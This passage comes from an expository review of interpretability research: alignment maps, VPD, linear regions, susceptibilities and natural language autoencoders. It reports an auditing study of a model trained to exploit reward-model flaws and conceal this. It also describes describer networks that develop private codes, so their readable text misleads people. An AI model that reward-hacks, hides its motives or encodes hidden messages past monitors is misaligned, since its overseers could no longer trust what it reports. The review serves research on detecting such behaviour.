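Rotations gave the same pattern that Geiger and colleagues found, with the two comparisons easy to find in the first layer and much harder to find by the third. This pattern seems to show where the network computes the comparisons, but it disappeared with the flexible map, which had close to perfect accuracy in every layer. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights that had never been trained on the task.

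For one algorithm, which stores the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% even with flexible maps. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small, since the activations did seem to contain information about the first object. A learned map can therefore fall well short of what the theorem allows.

The language-model experiments used *indirect object identification*, a task in which a model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is the name that appears only once, here "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. Sutter and colleagues looked for it in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

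Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. With flexible maps, the researchers could still match the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was 100% at every size when the weights were random. The small models scored lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, their activations bunch together in a way that makes it harder for a map to recover the input.

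The 410-million-parameter model began answering correctly after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout, including before training. One- and two-layer maps reached a perfect score only as training went on. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy followed a similar path to the model's.

These results show that a perfect score from an eight-layer map is no evidence of what the model has learned. A model with random weights has not learned to track who is giving what to whom, so the map must be computing this itself. The scores from simpler maps are more informative, because they rise with training.

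### Too many assumptions or too few

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in some other form. If they allow any map, every algorithm passes the test, so a pass provides no information about the network. They want to use causal abstraction to learn how networks represent information, but they must assume part of the answer before running the test.

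One compromise is to penalise complicated maps. Researchers faced the same difficulty with probes, because a powerful probe can learn to compute a property itself. They tried correcting for how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring the length of the description it needed. According to Sutter and colleagues, these methods never settled the argument. Setting a penalty requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, and nobody has a principled way to do that. A heavy penalty on curved maps would also bring back much of the linearity assumption.

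Comparing trained and untrained models avoids some of this difficulty. If a two-layer map scores much better on a trained model than on the same model with random weights, training has changed something that the map can use. But this doesn't prove that the model uses the proposed variable. Training might only have made the input easier to recover, leaving the map to compute the variable from it.

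Requiring maps to work on new inputs is more promising. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, accuracy was low, as one would expect if the map had memorised how particular names affect the activations. A variable for who is giving should work for any name. But new sentences with familiar names were not enough to expose the problem, since the perfect scores on untrained models also came from sentences held out of the training set.

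A stricter test also changes the parts of the network that the explanation treats as irrelevant. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) includes such changes in its error measure, so an explanation scores badly if those parts affect the output. This could catch a map that stores information identifying the input in the spare entries and relies on it to produce answers. But researchers would have to test the map on changes it had not been trained on. Otherwise a flexible map could probably learn to pass this test too, since each extra swap only adds one more combination for it to send to a suitable activation.

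Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think the variable is stored linearly. The evidence for using linear maps in language models is reasonable but incomplete. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable non-linearly, although it acknowledged the circular representations of days and months and the "onion" representations in small recurrent networks. The lack of examples is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because most searches have used linear maps.

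Linear maps improved along with the Pythia model. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that this also favours linearity, but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task. Geiger and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2023. Rotations failed on small random networks, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because there was more random structure to search through.

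### How a linear swap can mislead

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap along a single direction can have the predicted effect by opening a route that the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

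The third unit carries x to the output. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 5. Swapping the third unit gives an output of 5, as it should.

Now suppose we swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units equally. The base is at 1/√2 along this direction and the source is at 5/√2. Moving the base to the source's position adds 2 to each of the first two units, so the hidden units become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as before. The difference between the two inputs came from a unit with no influence on the output, and the swap transferred it to a unit that is normally inactive. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the network stores x in the first two units.

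Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names in one layer's MLP. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. Swapping along the learned direction removed 47% of the model's preference for the right name, but swapping the MLP's entire activation slightly strengthened that preference. When they deleted the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the 47% fell to 13.5%. Swapping along a direction learned in the residual stream, which the researchers considered genuine, removed 141%, so the model came to prefer the wrong name.

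Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling such effects illusions. They argued that a faithful representation will often extend into directions that later layers ignore, because nothing makes inputs vary only in directions that matter. They also showed that, by the standard of the deletion test, the genuine route in the toy network would be an illusion too. When they applied the test to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the number, deleting the part that has no effect on the output left only a fifth of the swap's effect, so the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

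This calculation depends on whether one rescales what remains of the third unit's direction to length 1, the length used in Makelov and colleagues' formula for a swap. Rescaling restores the full effect, but it does so for the misleading direction too. The deletion test therefore fails to separate the two directions in this toy network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues noted that rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions. They think this matters less in real models, where such a rotation would have to mix different components.

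Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. The swap in the MLP changed the model's answer only 4% of the time, compared with about 70% for the residual stream in their own tests, so they would have concluded that the search had found nothing. A measure based on preferences can exaggerate small effects. For instance, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name halves but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so three components with effects of this size could together reverse it. Wu and colleagues had a stronger objection to a separate experiment on factual recall, because Makelov and colleagues had learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction could simply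 make the model return one particular answer.

The reply shows that high accuracy on varied, unseen examples makes a spurious match less likely, but not that a highly accurate match is faithful. If faithfulness concerns what the network actually computes, a route that carries information only during a swap should not count, even if the swap works well.

### Connecting two unrelated features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a version of the problem that doesn't need silent or disconnected units. It needs one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that steers the output. A linear map can join these directions, so that moving an activation from one group to the other also pushes it along the steering direction. The researchers prove such a map exists whenever the groups are compact and far enough apart relative to the push needed to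 change the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

They demonstrated this with a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The woman next to the counter" would continue with "are". Their maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations, adding a linear adjustment to just two of the rotated coordinates. In Pythia-1B, these maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number, even though the model treats the two as unrelated.

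The same thing happened with a rule that, unlike the previous one, is a plausible explanation. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and an earlier benchmark had suggested that language models might have a variable for this. If a model does, replacing the variable's value with the one from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible maps seemed to find one.

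Several checks suggested that the match was spurious. When the researchers plotted the two coordinates, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by ten. For grammatical number (whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural), which is a genuine feature, the two directions lined up. Maps could also use the carry to shift answers by amounts other than ten. Removing both coordinates from the model's activations lowered its accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random coordinates left it at 99.1%.

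The last check isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The results also don't rule out a carry variable, since Llama might store one non-linearly. But the checks compared the proposed variable with the model's normal operation, which the swaps alone could not do.

Checking for unnatural activations may not be enough to detect these false matches. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies swaps that push activations to values ordinary inputs never produce, as happened with the silent unit in the toy network. But when a map connects two features that are both active in normal use, the new activation can be close to ones that ordinary inputs often produce. For example, the swap from a masculine to a feminine subject might produce an activation much like the one for a plural subject, which would look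 normal even though no sentence about one woman would have produced it.

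## Methods based on weights, exact regions and responses to perturbation

An alignment map can miss a variable if it is too simple and create one if it is too flexible. Some researchers avoid this problem by not translating activations. They split up a network's weights, calculate exactly where its output is linear, or measure how its parts respond to small changes in the data. None of these methods starts by assuming that features are directions, but all need other assumptions.

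### Splitting up the weights

A transcoder imitates part of a network with a second network of a different shape, so it can end up with a lookup table where the original has a calculation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, keep the original network and divide its weights into parts. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each table of weights W as a sum:

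W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term UVᵀ is a *subcomponent*. It projects the incoming activation onto the direction V and adds that amount of the direction U to the output. There can be more subcomponents than W has rows or columns, so the method can work even if the network uses superposition. The remainder Δ makes the total equal to the original weights.

There are infinitely many ways to write W as such a sum. VPD searches for one in which the network needs very few subcomponents for any given input. To estimate which ones it needs, Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network that takes in the original network's activations from every layer and gives each subcomponent a *causal importance* between 0 and 1 for each token. An importance of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, fully or partly, should not affect the output, while 1 means that the original network needs all of it.

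The researchers check these values by running the network with the subcomponents turned down by various amounts. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.3 can have any strength from 30% to 100%, and one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0% to 100%. The output should stay the same for every permitted combination, which is a much stricter test than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once.

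A small example shows why they need the stricter test. Suppose a network only multiplies its input by 3, and its training data contain only the inputs 1 and 2. A bad decomposition could split the weight into 3 + 3 − 3 and mark the first part as important only for input 1, the second as important only for input 2, and the −3 as never important. Keeping only the important part gives the right answer for both inputs. But leaving the second part on for input 1 gives 6 instead of 3, which shows that the split is wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a larger version with a separate component for every training input, which would be a lookup table made of weights.

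Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms. Two measure how much the output changes when the strengths of the subcomponents vary. One uses random strengths, and the other uses a search for the permitted strengths that change the output most. An importance penalty adds up the causal importances, so that few subcomponents count as needed. Another penalty keeps the remainder Δ small.

The last term, a frequency penalty, discourages subcomponents from having several unrelated functions. With its exponent set to 1, the penalty for a subcomponent that is fully important for 100 tokens in a batch is 100 × log₂(101), or about 666. If two subcomponents are each fully important for 50 of those tokens instead, the total is about 567, so splitting the functions between them reduces the penalty. The importance penalty would be 100 in both cases.

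VPD is the third version of this approach. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from early 2025, needed a great deal of compute because each component was as large as the whole network. Later that year, stochastic parameter decomposition replaced those components with subcomponents and tested these at random strengths. Researchers applied both methods mainly to toy models. VPD added the search for damaging combinations and the frequency penalty.

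### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents across its 24 weight matrices, but the decomposition used only about 10,000. On average, 205 were important for a given token.

The original model's loss was 2.71. Running all the subcomponents without the remainder gave 2.72, and using random strengths gave 2.84. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero gave 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. These subcomponents therefore leave out much of what the model learned later.

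Bushnaq and colleagues found a more serious weakness when they searched for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions match. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320, so some of these combinations matter a great deal. This makes it harder to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model, because a subcomponent that is unimportant for one input may be important for another.

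Bushnaq and colleagues think they can make the decomposition more robust, but they don't want it to have to withstand every possible combination. A search over combinations could exploit small amounts of interference from barely active circuits, and so rule out a description that is accurate for practical purposes. They don't have a firm answer for how much robustness is enough.

VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts when the researchers trained each method in its usual way. This advantage disappeared when they trained the methods for the same objective, although VPD did better than transcoders on objectives it had not been trained for.

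VPD had a clearer advantage in the number of subcomponents it regularly used, which stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available eightfold. Transcoders used more features whenever they had a larger dictionary. These results suggest that the number of subcomponents VPD uses depends more on the network than on how many the researchers make available.

VPD can also find computations that span more than one of a transformer's standard parts. The subcomponents involved in attending to the previous token had large weights in several attention heads, although a single head had seemed responsible.

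Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its output direction to favour the letter "o", and the model began to predict surprised faces. They say they picked an easy case for this test. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects than the edit. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning disturbed nearby text less than the edit did but did no better across the whole dataset.

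VPD moves the sparsity assumption from activations to weights. Its creators assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. They measure simplicity by the length of a description of the weights used, which they admit is "merely a proxy" for the length of a description of the computation. For example, VPD would count two subcomponents whether they simply add up or interact in a complicated way at a later neuron. VPD's graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone.

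### Exact explanations from linear regions

In a network made only of linear layers and ReLUs, parts of the behaviour have an exact and simple description. For any input, each neuron is either on, with a positive output, or off, with an output of zero. Across all inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a single linear function. These inputs form a region with flat sides, each described by a linear inequality.

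Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, use these regions to explain why a network made one decision and not another. Suppose a car's controller has one input, x, the speed at which an obstacle is approaching, and one neuron:

h = ReLU(x − 2)

The score for braking is h and the score for continuing is 1. At x = 5 the neuron is on, which requires x > 2, and braking has the higher score, which requires x > 3. The method uses linear programming, a standard kind of optimisation, to remove conditions that follow from the others, so it drops x > 2 and returns x > 3 as the reason for braking.

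To explain why the car didn't continue, the method first checks whether continuing could score higher than braking with the neuron still on. It could, for x between 2 and 3, so the method uses the difference between the two scores as the explanation. Braking won because that difference, x − 3, was positive.

At x = 1 the neuron is off, and braking can't win anywhere in that region. The method then switches neurons on or off, first one at a time and then in larger groups, until it finds a pattern in which braking can win. Here switching the one neuron is enough, and the method returns the condition that separates the two regions: the car didn't brake because x was not above 2. Woods and colleagues call such answers minimally complete. But this one is misleading about what would make the car brake, since the car would still continue at x = 2.5.

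The search can also take a very long time. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about a million for 20 neurons. Many patterns never occur, and Woods and colleagues expect the search usually to stop early, but they report no experiments on how often it does. Explaining why the network made its actual choice takes less computation, roughly one linear program per neuron.

The description of a region may be unreadable even when it is quick to compute, because every inequality can involve every input variable and larger networks have more inequalities. Listing the region's corners instead gives the range of each input, but a box in D dimensions has 2ᴰ corners, which is 16 for a controller with four inputs and about 10²³⁶ for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. The method therefore suits small control systems best. It doesn't apply to transformers, because their attention layers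 are not made of linear pieces.

Without sparsity, these explanations can still be exact, but they aren't readable. Woods and colleagues suggest training networks to have more zero weights, which would leave fewer variables in each inequality.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Finding the exact smallest part of a network that can do a task also takes a lot of computation. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of this problem for multilayer perceptrons have no efficient algorithm, and often no efficient way to approximate the answer, if P ≠ NP. This assumption means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

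Their proofs show that a fast method for finding circuits would also solve other famously hard problems. One of these is Clique, the problem of finding a group of a given size in which everyone knows everyone else. An algorithm that solved every case of Clique quickly would prove that P = NP.

Adolfi and colleagues also show that many of these problems remain hard when the size of the circuit or the network is limited. These results assume FPT ≠ W[1], which is stronger than the still unproven assumption that P ≠ NP. It implies that no algorithm for Clique can keep the explosive growth in its running time dependent only on the size of the group it looks for. Neither assumption depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than both.

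According to these worst-case results, no fast method works for every network, but trained networks could be easier.

Researchers can also accept a weaker kind of minimal circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares four kinds using a toy network with two true-or-false inputs, x₁ and x₂. The network has six parts and combines their outputs with XOR. Part 1 outputs x₂, parts 2 and 3 each output x₁, parts 4 and 5 each output x₁ XOR x₂, and part 6 always outputs 0. Parts 2 and 3 cancel out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network outputs x₂.

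| Kind of circuit | What must be true of it | Example (parts kept) |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is essential | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | 1 |

The number of checks needed to find a quasi-minimal circuit grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so a network with 10,000 parts needs about 14. Finding a locally minimal circuit in the same network can take on the order of 10,000², or 100 million, checks. Each check can also be slow, especially if it has to prove that a circuit matches the network over a continuous range of inputs, as Hadad and colleagues did for image classifiers.

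The toy network also shows that the smallest circuit isn't always the most faithful description. Part 1 gives the right output every time, but describing the network as part 1 alone would leave out four active parts that cancel each other out.

### Measuring how components respond

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrow a method from physics, where researchers learn about a material's structure by disturbing it slightly. They ask how a network's components would respond to a small change in its data, such as slightly more legal text.

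They start with a range of networks whose weights are close to the trained ones, giving more weight to those with a lower loss. A change in the data would shift this range. For a component C, such as an attention head, they measure φ, the increase in loss when only C's weights vary. The component's *susceptibility* is the rate at which the average of φ changes as the share h of new data rises from zero:

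χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

The angle brackets mean an average over the nearby networks, and nβ sets how strongly that average favours a low loss. Measuring χ directly would require many versions of the data, but Baker and colleagues prove that it equals a covariance for the original data:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. To study one token, the researchers replace the loss on the new data with the loss on that token. Suppose three variations of a head give φ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and ΔL values for a token of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The two rise together, so their covariance is positive and the susceptibility is about −0.013. Variations that damage the head also make the model worse at predicting this token, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head suppresses the token.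 In practice, the researchers first subtract each head's average over all tokens.

They tested this on a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and no MLPs. They made a table of its attention heads' susceptibilities to many tokens and used principal component analysis to find patterns in it. The strongest pattern reflected where words begin and end. The second separated the heads that continue repeated text from the rest, which matched an induction circuit that earlier work had found by other means. The same circuit appeared in all four separately trained copies of the model.

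This is encouraging, but the induction pattern accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. Keeping just enough directions to explain 95% of the variation would have discarded it. The method also introduces its own linear assumptions, because it measures only the first-order response to a tiny change and the analysis looks for linear patterns in those responses.

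In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities. They found 510 interpretable groups in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. One contained the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, and another the commas in lists of email addresses. The groups remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Half of the groups matched SAE features from the larger Pythia-70M. This is some evidence that the two methods detect the same structure, but it doesn't show whether the unmatched groups reflect real structure in the model.

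A better test uses systems whose structure is already known. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) studied 38,019 simple machines that read a string and decide whether it contains an A or a 0. All the machines gave the right answers on a set of test strings, but they used different mechanisms. In some machines, accepted and rejected strings passed through separate intermediate states, while in others they shared states.

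The researchers proved that when a machine has separate paths, two underlying patterns are enough to account for certain blocks of its table of susceptibilities. In their numerical tests, the converse also held, and any machine whose states could be divided to produce blocks this simple had separate paths. Susceptibilities could therefore distinguish mechanisms that the test answers could not. However, these machines are far simpler than neural networks.

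Baker and colleagues call the quality of the sampling in neural networks their main limitation. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined the standard sampler in Pythia-1B. With the usual settings, it moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the settings were strict enough to prevent this, the results reflected the researchers' starting assumptions about the weights rather than the model. Ji and colleagues measured a related quantity, the local learning coefficient, so they haven't shown that susceptibilities fail the same way. But researchers estimate both with the same kind of sampler, and a response measured far from the trained weights may describe a different model.

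*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises a separate problem. A susceptibility is an average over sampled weights, so it doesn't show whether a network would respond the same way if researchers continued its training several times.

### How far a method may rewrite the network

Splitting a network's weights produces a new description of the same network, while training a sparse transformer from scratch produces a different network. The compositional framework of Gauderis and colleagues orders such methods by how much of the original network each must preserve. Methods that need to preserve less can reveal simpler parts, but those parts are harder to trace back to the original.

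The framework counts a rewriting as an improvement if it shortens the description without making the parts harder for people to interpret. In one example, a linear classifier uses 64 input features to identify an animal and its colour. Gauderis and colleagues count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection. Written as a single table of weights, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. A version in which the animal and colour calculations share an intermediate step takes 1,824 bits, and removing the colour calculation's link to that step reduces this to 1,744. The last version is also the easiest to follow, because one can study the colour calculation without the animal one. Gauderis and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the idea and haven't tested the framework on a large trained network.

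Their ranking runs from methods that don't rewrite the network at all to methods that needn't preserve any of it:

| Example | What has to match the original | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps of important inputs | The method doesn't describe internal parts | Different mechanisms that give the same outputs |
| Analysis of attention heads | The network's own parts stay as they are | Mechanisms that cross parts or occupy a piece of one |
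| Transcoders for single layers | Each replacement matches the part it replaces | Patterns that span several parts |
| Attribution graphs | Only the whole network's behaviour | Which original component did what, without a further assumption such as linearity |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Nothing | How any existing network works |

Baker and colleagues measured whole attention heads, so their version of susceptibilities could miss computation spread across several heads, like the kind VPD found. VPD doesn't fit neatly into one row. Its subcomponents and remainder add up exactly to each original weight matrix, so researchers can always say where in the network a subcomponent belongs. But when they keep only the important subcomponents to make an explanation short enough to read, training requires the result to match the original model only at the final output.

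## Using a second neural network to describe the first

Researchers who describe a network using directions, linear regions or weight subcomponents choose that form of description before they examine the network. They can also train a second language model to describe the first one's activations in ordinary sentences. This describer has no fixed list of features, so it might report information that the network stores in a curve or some other nonlinear form. But the same freedom lets a powerful describer infer things that the first network never computed. Unrestricted alignment maps have the same problem, because researchers can use them to find almost any algorithm in almost any network.

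### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built describers called natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three of Anthropic's models: Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the model it describes, and it works in three steps:

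1. Researchers run the original model on a text and record its activation at one token, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The *verbaliser* receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it.
3. The *reconstructor*, which has only the model's layers up to the one under study, reads the passages and produces an estimate of the activation.

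As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the squared reconstruction error. The reconstructor learns from this error directly, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to smaller errors. Training at this stage doesn't use examples of correct descriptions, because nobody knows what a correct description would be.

Nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable, and in some early runs it turned into garbled words even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore start with an easier task. They show Claude Opus 4.5 passages that break off partway and ask it what a language model would be thinking about at that point. The verbaliser learns to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages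 the verbaliser from moving far from the style of these guesses.

The reconstructions accounted for about 30% to 40% of the variation in activations after the first stage and 60% to 80% at the end. Training took a lot of computing power. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end AI chips. The verbaliser also writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so using it on every token of a long document is impractical.

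### What researchers found with the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written anything, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit". To test whether the model was planning this rhyme, they edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme.

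In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model wrote in it, as if the model had classified the user as not really an English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language.

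In a third case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

A harder test used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor that had an NLA but no access to the training data found this motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts, though auditors with other interpretability tools found it less than 3% of the time.

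It is also unclear whether the successful descriptions drew on the activation or on the verbaliser's weights. The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained what that model had learned about reward models. It could have mentioned their flaws even if the activation contained little about them. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, but it matters to anyone who wants a faithful description of a particular activation. The results also depended on the layer, since NLAs for a later layer described the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

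### How much of the text is invented

One description of the couplet's activations included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Researchers can measure such inventions by splitting a description into claims and having a language model check each one against the input text. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives results for a smaller replication and quotes Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6.

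| NLA | Share of checked claims that the input text did not support | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 36% for themes, 72% for named people or things, 76% for details | *How robust are natural language autoencoders* |
| Replication on Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | *How robust are natural language autoencoders* |
| Four released NLAs for open models | 76% to 93% | Lek and colleagues |

The claim people sometimes make that Anthropic's NLAs invent things 35% to 75% of the time seems to come from rounding the numbers in the first row. If so, it concerns statements about the input text, which anyone with the text can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not measure how often statements about the model's reasoning were wrong, and they caution that the results for input text may not apply to such statements.

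The rows aren't strictly comparable. Lek and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the text neither stated nor implied it, while the replication excluded claims that nobody could check and gave partial credit for others. False claims are often close to the truth. For example, when a passage discussed Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

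The studies differ on whether reinforcement learning makes invented claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the Qwen2.5-7B replication, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. Model size or judging could explain the difference, because the open models are smaller than Opus 4.6 and each study used its own judge. None of the studies found that ordinary NLA training made invented claims less common.

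### Why good reconstruction does not make the text true

A description only has to identify an activation for the reconstructor to recover it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first helps explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that used only what the phrases have in common would produce the same estimate of the activation from both, so they would get the same score. A false description that led to that estimate would get the same score too.

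*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for false statements about each text and used them in the first stage of training. After reinforcement learning, the NLA accounted for 68% of the variation in activations, compared with 70% for one that had started with sincere guesses, yet only 0.7% of its claims were true. One likely reason it could still reconstruct the activations is that the last passage in each description usually quoted the final word of the text correctly, and most of the reconstruction depended on that passage. An NLA whose first stage of training used only the last passage of each guess still reached 67%.

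The score can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation of fixed length that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Suppose a description correctly says that it is horizontal. Left and right are still equally likely and average out to zero, so the description doesn't reduce the expected squared error of the best guess. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to choose "right", so the description earns a reward. On three open models, Flow-NLA limited the growth in unsupported claims while keeping much of the gain in useful information.

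A more serious problem is that the verbaliser and reconstructor can develop a private code. Suppose a story is about a merchant who sells either red or blue cloth, and the story never mentions the merchant's age. The verbaliser could write "the merchant is old" when the cloth is red and "the merchant is young" when it is blue. If the reconstructor learned the same convention, it could recover the colour every time, but a person reading the description would be misled about the merchant's age and wouldn't learn the colour of the cloth.

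*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found codes like this in small models trained on template stories, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. Changing a coded claim noticeably worsened the reconstruction in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8% to 23% with a separate one trained without the pair's descriptions. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

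Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their own NLAs for codes by rewording the descriptions, shuffling the passages and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on phrasing or order. It is weaker evidence against a code made of false statements, because a statement such as "the merchant is old" keeps its meaning when translated.

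Dingeto tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true figure is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive, but the result suggests that the score depends much more on the general topic than on specific facts.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the original model alongside simple linear predictors, so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. This removed the codes in the small models. In Pythia-160M, a verbaliser's statements about which words were in the text were true about 45% of the time, compared with 6% without the remedy. But the method can't be applied to a model that has already been trained, and it trains the network to fit the linearity assumption for the chosen facts.

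### Asking questions about an activation

An NLA decides what to mention, so it may not mention the thing a researcher wants to know. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead trained describers that take one or more activations together with a question, such as whether a review is positive. An activation oracle learns from examples with known answers, and has no reconstructor. The researchers used about a million examples of three kinds:

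- Questions about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone it should use.
- Yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true.
- Requests for up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations in a text.

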